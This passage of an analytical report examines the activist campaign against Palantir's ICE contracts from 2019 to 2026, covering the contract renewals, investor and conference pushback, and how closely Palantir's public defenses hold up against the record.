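In Bloomberg's *Palantir Dropped by Berkeley Privacy Conference After Complaints*, Chris Hoofnagle, one of the organizers, said that attendees had voiced serious opposition to Palantir and that the protesters' demonstration played no part in the decision to drop the company. He did not credit the letter, but it probably helped by giving the conference's community of privacy scholars an objection to rally around.

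Two conferences for women in technology then dropped Palantir as a sponsor. Lesbians Who Tech ended its sponsorship deal and returned the money, citing human rights concerns among its members, according to Price and Chan's *LGBTQ tech group Lesbians Who Tech ditches Palantir as a conference sponsor*. The Grace Hopper Celebration, the largest such conference, dropped Palantir after seven years, though a petition to its organizers, AnitaB.org, had only 362 supporters. The conference kept Microsoft and Raytheon, which also worked for ICE or the border agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top data firm cites hypocrisy in boycott over ICE work*. Women at Palantir wrote to the organizers to defend their work.

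### The 2019 renewals

Mijente failed to stop the two contract decisions it most wanted to block. ICE's order for ICM was due to end on September 25, 2019. On August 19, a federal contracting site published ICE's decision to keep Palantir, with the price blacked out. In Vice's *ICE Just Renewed Its Contract With Palantir*, Mijente said anyone could read the hidden price, $49,874,018.14, by copying and pasting it.

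The order covered one year and gave ICE the option of two more. Government Technology's *ICE Renews Controversial Palantir Software Contract* breaks the sum down into about $16 million for the first year, $14.7 million for the second and $14.8 million for the third, plus about $4 million for enhancements. That averages more than $16 million a year. ICE had paid about $10 million a year between 2014 and 2019, according to Washington Technology's *ICE extends Palantir's case management contract* (2019). So Palantir had a bigger contract after the protests than before, and ICE renewed it again in 2022.

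ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019) explains why the agency would not switch from Palantir. ICM runs on Gotham, and only Palantir can change Gotham's source code. The company does not let resellers or partners use that code. ICE had asked in May whether other companies could support the system, but none of the four that answered met its requirements. ICE also reasoned that replacing ICM so soon after it became fully operational in August 2017 would waste the considerable sum already spent on it.

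This confirms half of Mijente's reasoning. ICE did depend on Palantir, and the agency would have had real trouble if the company had refused. But the same dependence made ICE a very secure customer. Losing a conference sponsorship or a few recruits mattered little compared with $50 million that no competitor could bid for.

The student pledge began in September 2019 and the 16-campus protest took place in November, both too late to affect ICE's decision on ICM. They could have affected only FALCON, whose contract came up for renewal on November 27.

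The FALCON contract also continued past that date. In August 2020 TechCrunch's *Palantir’s S-1 alludes to controversial work with ICE as a risk factor* (2020) described both contracts as current and worth as much as $92 million together, which matches the $42 million for FALCON plus the ICM renewal. None of these accounts gives a date or a separate price for an extension, and ICE may have continued the existing deal, which Axios had reported could run through 2021. If the November date was when ICE could choose to extend that deal, the decision was ICE's, and Palantir could not have let the contract lapse.

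ICE's later switch from FALCON to HSI's own RAVEn is not evidence that Palantir gave in to anyone.

### Investors and the 2020 stock listing

Starting in May 2019, Mijente urged investors not to buy into Palantir, which was preparing to go public. When the company set its listing for September 2020, Mijente organized a week of protests, according to Vice's *Activists Are Protesting Against Palantir Across the Country This Week*. The protests included street theater in New York and a "good riddance" party in Palo Alto, which Palantir was leaving for Denver. At a protest in Denver against the company's arrival, groups smashed a Palantir-themed piñata.

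Several other organizations spoke up that month, for reasons of their own:

- The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage more than $4 trillion, objected to the founders' special voting rights. That complaint was about shareholders' power and had nothing to do with ICE.
- The Investor Alliance for Human Rights warned of risks from the ICE work and from the founders' control. It had published a first briefing on ICE and DHS in November 2019.
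- Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Jesús García asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, to look into what Palantir had disclosed.
- Amnesty International called on the company to stop working for ICE until it could show that it was not contributing to human rights violations.

The ACLU joined No Tech for ICE. Palantir still went public on September 30, and the market valued it at $22 billion on its first day, according to International Business Times' *Before Secretive Palantir Went Public, AOC Warned SEC Of 'Material Risks' To*.

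Investors who objected had little power. The founders kept 49.99 percent of the votes. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *New Investor Briefing Highlights Significant Social and Governance Risks at Palantir* (2020) quoted Palantir's warning that this would "effectively eliminate" other shareholders' influence over important transactions. Gonzalez thought the founders had designed the voting structure so they could ignore pushback.

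Palantir told investors in its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* that activists had protested at its properties and that their criticism could cause dissatisfaction among customers, investors and employees. The passage reports no lost business, and companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It is therefore weak evidence for Vice's view that the protests had become a serious problem.

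Palantir also warned of the opposite danger, that "being perceived as yielding to activism targeted at certain customers" could damage its relationships with government agencies. If the company meant this, it would have seen dropping ICE under pressure as risky even if the ICE contracts were small, because the Army or the FBI might wonder whether Palantir would drop them next. Mijente's argument does not adequately account for this risk.

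### Mijente and other groups in 2025 and 2026

Mijente began campaigning against Palantir again after ICE ordered ImmigrationOS. In June 2025 it published a post called "5 Things You Should Know to Fight Against Palantir", and in August it wrote that it had "joined dozens of other movement groups" in a national campaign called Purge Palantir, which it did not claim to lead. It has also been visiting communities across Arizona to teach residents about the technology companies' contracts, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tech firms’ ICE ties spotlighted by #NoTechForICE campaign*.

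On March 3, 2026, Mijente, Purge Palantir and local groups protested outside Palantir's new office in Aventura, Florida. Reta reported in *Protests follow Palantir into South Florida* that Cathy Carrillo, a Mijente organizer, called the protest the first event of "Palantir's Unwelcoming Party" and said more would follow.

In June, Mijente, Just Futures Law and the Surveillance Resistance Lab published *The Tech Behind ICE*, a successor to Mijente's 2018 report. The total value of immigration enforcement contracts at the 11 technology companies they studied doubled to just over $310 million in 2025 and reached $513 million in 2026, with much of the growth coming from Palantir and the defense company Anduril, according to beSpacific's *Report sheds light on ICE’s booming arsenal of hi-tech surveillance tools*. Guerrero reported that contracts in the first four months of the year exceeded the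 previous year's total by 65 percent.

The group has also gone back to Washington, which it had largely given up on in 2018. In July 2026 its political director, Tania Unzueta, testified at a shadow hearing, an unofficial session held by members of Congress. She asked Congress to investigate companies like Palantir and to defund the agencies that buy from them. In her statement, printed with Paromita Shah's in *Witness Testimony* (2026), Unzueta said Palantir had "received" more than $1.8 billion in federal contracts since 2025. That figure includes the full $1 billion DHS purchase agreement, most of which agencies had not yet used.

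Other groups have organized much of the recent protest. On May 7, 2026, Representative Dan Goldman led a rally at Palantir's New York office. *Rep. Goldman Rallies With Immigration Advocates Against Palantir's Mass Surveillance Practices* (Office of Rep. Dan Goldman, 2026) lists five groups that joined, and Mijente is not among them. Tech Brew also did not name Mijente among the organizers of "Dump Big Tech", a week of protests across the country that included a stop at the same office. In New Jersey, an immigrant rights group pressed Democrats over campaign money from Palantir (Janoski, 2026, *Immigrant rights group targets N.J. Democrats over campaign cash from Palantir*).

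The New York City Comptroller revived the investors' argument in early 2026. In its *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, the office wrote that Palantir's reported work for ERO was a "stark reversal" of the company's 2020 position and could put long-term shareholder value at risk.

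## How Palantir and Alex Karp defended the work

Palantir gave its fullest defenses in two letters in 2020. It sent the first on January 10 to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them and had sent Palantir three critical pieces, including an essay by Mijente's Jacinta Gonzalez. Mijente answered that letter in February. Courtney Bowman, Palantir's director of privacy and civil liberties, wrote the second on September 18 to Amnesty International, which had asked how the company dealt with the human rights risks of its ICE contracts. Karp defended the work in interviews and a newspaper article, where he said less about how ICE is organized and more about who should decide immigration policy.

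### Working for HSI but not ERO

In a statement emailed to the New York Times in December 2018, which Vice later reprinted, Palantir distinguished HSI from ERO and wrote, "We do not work for E.R.O." In January 2020 Palantir (2020) added that supplying one part of ICE did not tie its software to what the other parts did. Palantir described the contracts accurately, since ICE bought ICM and FALCON for HSI. The principle is also reasonable, because a company that sells software to a city's detectives isn't automatically responsible for how the city runs its jail.

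But ERO could use the software without a contract for it, and DHS's 2016 disclosure indicated that ERO did so in civil cases. The Intercept reported that, according to the same disclosure, ICE's lawyers also used ICM when they represented the agency in deportation proceedings. Those lawyers belong to neither HSI nor ERO, and Palantir did not mention them in either letter.

In September 2020 Palantir denied that ERO had this access. It told Amnesty that ICM and FALCON were for HSI's exclusive use, and that the government's privacy assessments were "simply wrong and misleading" where they described or implied use by ERO (Palantir, 2020). Palantir's privacy staff were trying to get the wording changed.

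Palantir's engineers built and maintained ICM, so they may have had a better idea of which accounts could open it than the officials who wrote the assessments. But DHS publishes these assessments to tell the public how it handles personal data, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate ERO's access. Palantir cited no user list, permission settings or search logs to show that the assessments were wrong. It also denied only that the systems were available to ERO personnel "carrying out ERO functions", which might not cover a deportation officer on a joint team led by HSI, as in the 2017 operation against sponsors.

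Mijente also overstated its case. In its February reply, Mijente (2020) wrote that the software was "widely available to anyone within ICE", but The Intercept had written only that ICM "appears to be widely available to agents".

Later records don't establish who could search ICM before 2020. In March 2026 the ACLU described ICM as supporting criminal and civil deportation cases, but it cited The Intercept's documents and the same DHS assessment, so its description is not independent confirmation. ERO's use of ImmigrationOS since 2025 is weak evidence about the earlier period. Based on DHS's evidence, ERO probably had some access all along, but it is unknown how often its officers used it.

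The dispute over access matters less than both sides suggest, because HSI made civil arrests itself. Derek Benner, who led HSI, told a Senate committee that it was one of two ICE directorates "responsible for enforcing immigration laws" (Benner, 2019). Palantir acknowledged in January that HSI could arrest workers without legal status and hand them to ERO, and in September that HSI sometimes used ICM to manage worksite cases. Mijente answered that the software "funnels people into immigrant detention". That fairly describes those cases even if no ERO officer ever logged in, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed to each arrest.

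Later in January 2020, Karp made the company's position harder to defend. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told CNBC that "finding people in our country who are undocumented" was a "de minimis part of our work" (a very small one), and called the issue legitimate and complex. Vice presented his remark as an admission, as did Amnesty International's *Failing to Do Right* (2020), a briefing on Palantir's ICE contracts.

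Palantir complained to Amnesty that the media had taken Karp's words out of context to suggest that ERO used its software in deportations. The complaint is partly right, because Karp did not mention ERO in that sentence and HSI also looks for undocumented people. But he did say that finding undocumented people was part of Palantir's work. The rest of the sentence makes that part sound small without denying it, and no context that Palantir supplied changes what he said.

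### The 3.5 percent figure

Palantir also argued that the arrests Mijente objected to were a small part of what HSI did. In September 2020, it wrote that HSI made 44,069 arrests in 2018, and that only 1,525 of them, or 3.5 percent, were civil arrests of undocumented workers in worksite operations. HSI arrested about twice as many "child predators" (3,191) in the same period. ICM holds the files for all of these cases, so ending the contract would have disrupted the child exploitation investigations too, which is probably the best reason Palantir gave for staying.

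The arithmetic is correct. Albence (2019), then ICE's acting director, gave a House committee the same total for the 2018 fiscal year in *Statement of Matthew T. Albence*. But Palantir described all 44,069 as arrests made under HSI's mandate to fight transnational crime, and Albence's breakdown doesn't fit that description well. He counted 34,344 criminal arrests and 9,725 administrative ones, so 22 percent of HSI's arrests were for civil immigration violations. Palantir's figure of 1,525 covers about 16 percent of those and leaves out the other 8,200.

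It also leaves out criminal arrests at workplaces. ICE (2018) counted 779 of them, which brings worksite arrests to 2,304, or 5.2 percent of HSI's total.

Civil worksite arrests rose almost ninefold, from 172 the year before, but still made up only 3.5 percent of HSI's arrests that year. If HSI had made the same 44,069 arrests in both years, the share from civil worksite arrests would have grown from 0.4 percent to 3.5 percent.

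Mijente called Palantir's emphasis on the small share "outrageously misleading" and pointed out that HSI's raids had led to thousands of arrests. The 2,304 worksite arrests support that claim, although HSI did not make all of them in large raids. The increase is more useful than the share for judging Palantir's decision to renew in 2019, because it showed that Palantir's customer was expanding worksite enforcement. HSI opened 6,848 worksite investigations in fiscal 2018, up from 1,691. Since agents use ICM to manage investigations, that fourfold rise may be a better guide than arrests to how much of this work involved the software.

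Palantir's figures stop in September 2018, almost a year before the Mississippi raids. ICE arrested 680 people in those raids, equal to nearly half of all the civil worksite arrests in Palantir's count. Palantir noted that ICE had promptly released 300 of them on humanitarian grounds. Amnesty International answered that others were still in detention a year later and that ICE had deported some. It also argued that harm can be severe even when it affects few people. That argument is a good reply to the percentage, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the harm against the value of HSI's child exploitation cases.

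### Family separation

Under its 2018 "zero tolerance" policy, the Trump administration prosecuted adults who crossed the border illegally and took their children from them. Palantir pointed out in January 2020 that the Border Patrol had done this, and that the Border Patrol is part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a DHS agency separate from ICE. Palantir had no contracts with CBP under that administration, and in September it called the policy "abhorrent".

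The records Mijente gathered do not link ICM or FALCON to the family separations at the border, so Palantir had good grounds to object when critics blamed it for the separations. Reporters also mixed up the agencies. *Controversial Startup Palantir Denies Assisting ICE With Family Separations* (Pressman, 2019) assigned border enforcement to ERO while reporting a Palantir product manager's denial.

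Palantir's wording about CBP excluded earlier work. According to The Intercept, the company had played a largely secret role in supporting CBP's Analytical Framework for Intelligence, a data system that ICM users could also access. That role is not evidence that Palantir had a part in the separations.

Mijente used the term "family separation" more broadly, to include ICE's arrests of parents at work. Palantir replied that this strained the idea "ad absurdum", since the arrest of any parent for any reason would then violate human rights. Police arrest parents every day, and the effect on their children can't by itself make all those arrests wrong, so Mijente needs another reason why these arrests are unjust. Amnesty offered a few: workplace raids can involve racial profiling, they lead to long detentions, and they punish workers while their employers often avoid charges.

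The objection is much weaker against the 2017 operation, in which ICE was looking for adult relatives because they had come forward for a child. In February, Mijente called it "incontrovertible" that Palantir's software played a part in operations against these relatives, but ICE's plan shows only that the agency intended to use the software this way. Gonzalez had already raised the operation in her OpenGlobalRights essay, one of the pieces Palantir was answering in January. Palantir did not address the operation in either letter.

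### Supplying software, not data

Palantir also wrote that it only provides tools for combining and analyzing information that its customers can already get. It said it did not sell data, provide surveillance tools or analyze data for its customers. In September it added that it did not own the data. The records come from government agencies and data brokers, though people often mistakenly think Palantir owns them.

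However, ICM and FALCON are useful largely because they connect those records, which can give an agent a lead that no single record would. The government owns the data throughout, but the software makes the connections easy to find.

Gonzalez argued in her essay that ICE would likely arrest and deport far fewer people without technology like Palantir's. The Intercept found that ICE's planning documents called ICM "mission critical", which gives her argument some support. But she did not compare arrests with and without the software, and the Obama administration deported record numbers of people before ICM was fully operational. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

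Palantir's newer tools make the distinction between software and data less useful. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, ICE uses ELITE to find places where many people it might detain could be living. The tool's address scores appear to be new data it produces rather than records ICE already had, and they can affect where officers go.

*Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, January 2026) reported on criticism of a Palantir tool that allegedly used data from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to find people to arrest. Palantir could truthfully say that the government already held this information. But patients gave it to get medical care, and they object to its new use, regardless of who owns it.

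Palantir acknowledged that it had responsibilities despite the point about data. Bowman wrote in September 2020 that choosing customers and supporting their use of the software carried "earnest and real moral obligations".

### Who should set immigration policy

Karp's main argument, made in a September 2019 Washington Post article, was that policy should be set by "elected representatives and judges, not by unelected engineers running global businesses". He warned against technology executives who "try to impose their moral framework on America". Posner quoted both passages in *How Palantir Falls Short of Responsible Corporate Conduct*. TriplePundit described the article as critical of Google, which Karp compared unfavorably with Palantir for its attitude to national security work.

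That month he applied the argument to ICE in a Bloomberg interview, *Palantir CEO Karp on Silicon Valley, ICE, 2020 election* (2019). He said Palantir would provide software where democracy functioned and courts enforced checks and balances, remarks that Vice quoted in a hostile commentary. He said citizens who disagreed with a policy "should agitate for views we believe". He repeated the point on CNBC in January 2020, saying that Silicon Valley should not decide who lives in the country.

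This argument has considerable merit. Congress gave ICE its powers, courts can restrain it, and voters can replace the president who directs it. If a few companies could stop an agency from working whenever their engineers disliked its policies, they would have great power without having won an election. Mijente's own reasoning makes this worry more serious, because the more ICE depends on Palantir, the closer a withdrawal comes to a private veto over enforcement.

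Posner, who directs a center for business and human rights at New York University, replied that companies choose their customers and have to deal with the harm those relationships cause. He wrote that obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient. Declining a contract also leaves the law unchanged. ICE could have looked for another supplier or built its own tools, as it later did with RAVEn, even if that took longer and worked less well. Gonzalez rejected Karp's appeals to complexity, telling Vice that it was "a very simple issue" because Palantir's work and ICE's conduct were already extensively documented.

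Palantir's own decisions are hard to reconcile with Karp's argument. In September 2020 Bowman wrote that the company had "purposefully declined to take on contracts with ERO and CBP" under Trump because of possible human rights violations against migrants at the border and the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement inside the U.S." Both agencies were carrying out the policies of an elected president. By refusing to work with them, Palantir made the kind of moral judgment that Karp said companies should leave to voters, legislators and courts. It could still argue that HSI's work was worth supporting, but it would then be defending its own judgment, which critics can dispute.

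Bowman also conceded in the letter that HSI's closeness to civil enforcement raised "legitimate and important questions for us about our complicity" in lawful activities that might conflict with employees' values, and that many employees, including Bowman, thought HSI should spend its resources only on violent and organized crime. When Amnesty asked whether Palantir would provide a remedy for people harmed through the use of its products, Bowman did not offer one.

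Amnesty International replied that by refusing ERO's business, Palantir had shown that it understood the danger. It also objected that Palantir had described its safeguards only in general terms, without saying what risks it had found in the ICM and FALCON contracts or what it had done about them. Amnesty concluded that there was a "high risk" that the company was contributing to human rights violations. That conclusion is more cautious than Mijente's claims that Palantir was complicit, and it fits the evidence better, because the records seldom show what the software did in a particular arrest.

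### From refusing ERO to working for it

At Davos in January 2023, Karp said that employees who objected to Palantir's work for Western governments and militaries should leave, according to *Palantir’s CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers* (Gordon, 2023).

In April 2025 Palantir took on ImmigrationOS for ERO, the division it had refused to work for, so it could no longer defend itself by saying it worked only for HSI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Palantir had once said it was unwilling to let its tools broadly track immigrants across the country, but that this commitment "no longer holds". A decade earlier Karp had said that he respected "nothing" about Trump and that a deportation drive made "no sense". By December 2025 he was firmly defending Trump's immigration policies.

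Karp was entitled to change his mind about immigration, but Palantir still needed to address its 2020 reasons for turning ERO down. Trump was president again and pursuing mass deportation, so if the risk of disproportionate enforcement was a reason to refuse in his first term, it was at least as strong a reason in his second.

Karp has since argued, including on CNBC, that Palantir's software protects constitutional rights. In February 2026 he said that freedom from unwarranted surveillance requires technical systems that limit what users can see and allow oversight of their use. Software can do this by checking an officer's permissions before opening a record and by logging each search so that supervisors or courts can look for abuse.

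But ICE largely influences who gets permission and whether anyone reviews the logs, so the protection depends heavily on the agency that Karp's system is supposed to restrain. Loftus reported in 2026 that ICE had given new hires access to restricted information on a Palantir app. In the Maine lawsuit, the government was able to count the ICM profiles of observers and protesters, which suggests that it could trace the profiles. But the controls did not prevent an agent from creating them, and the public learned much of what it knows about the profiles because the observers sued.

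In November 2026, just after the midterm elections, Karp agreed with Trump that the immigration crackdown had gone too far. Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026) reported that Karp told Politico he was glad Trump was saying "in public now what I've been saying in private". There is no public record of those private remarks. Karp also had reasons to distance himself from the policy, since congressional investigations were approaching and Palantir had hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser.

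If Karp's account is true, he had doubts about the crackdown while he defended it in public and his company built software for it. In 2020 Palantir had cited similar doubts as its reason for refusing ERO's contracts.
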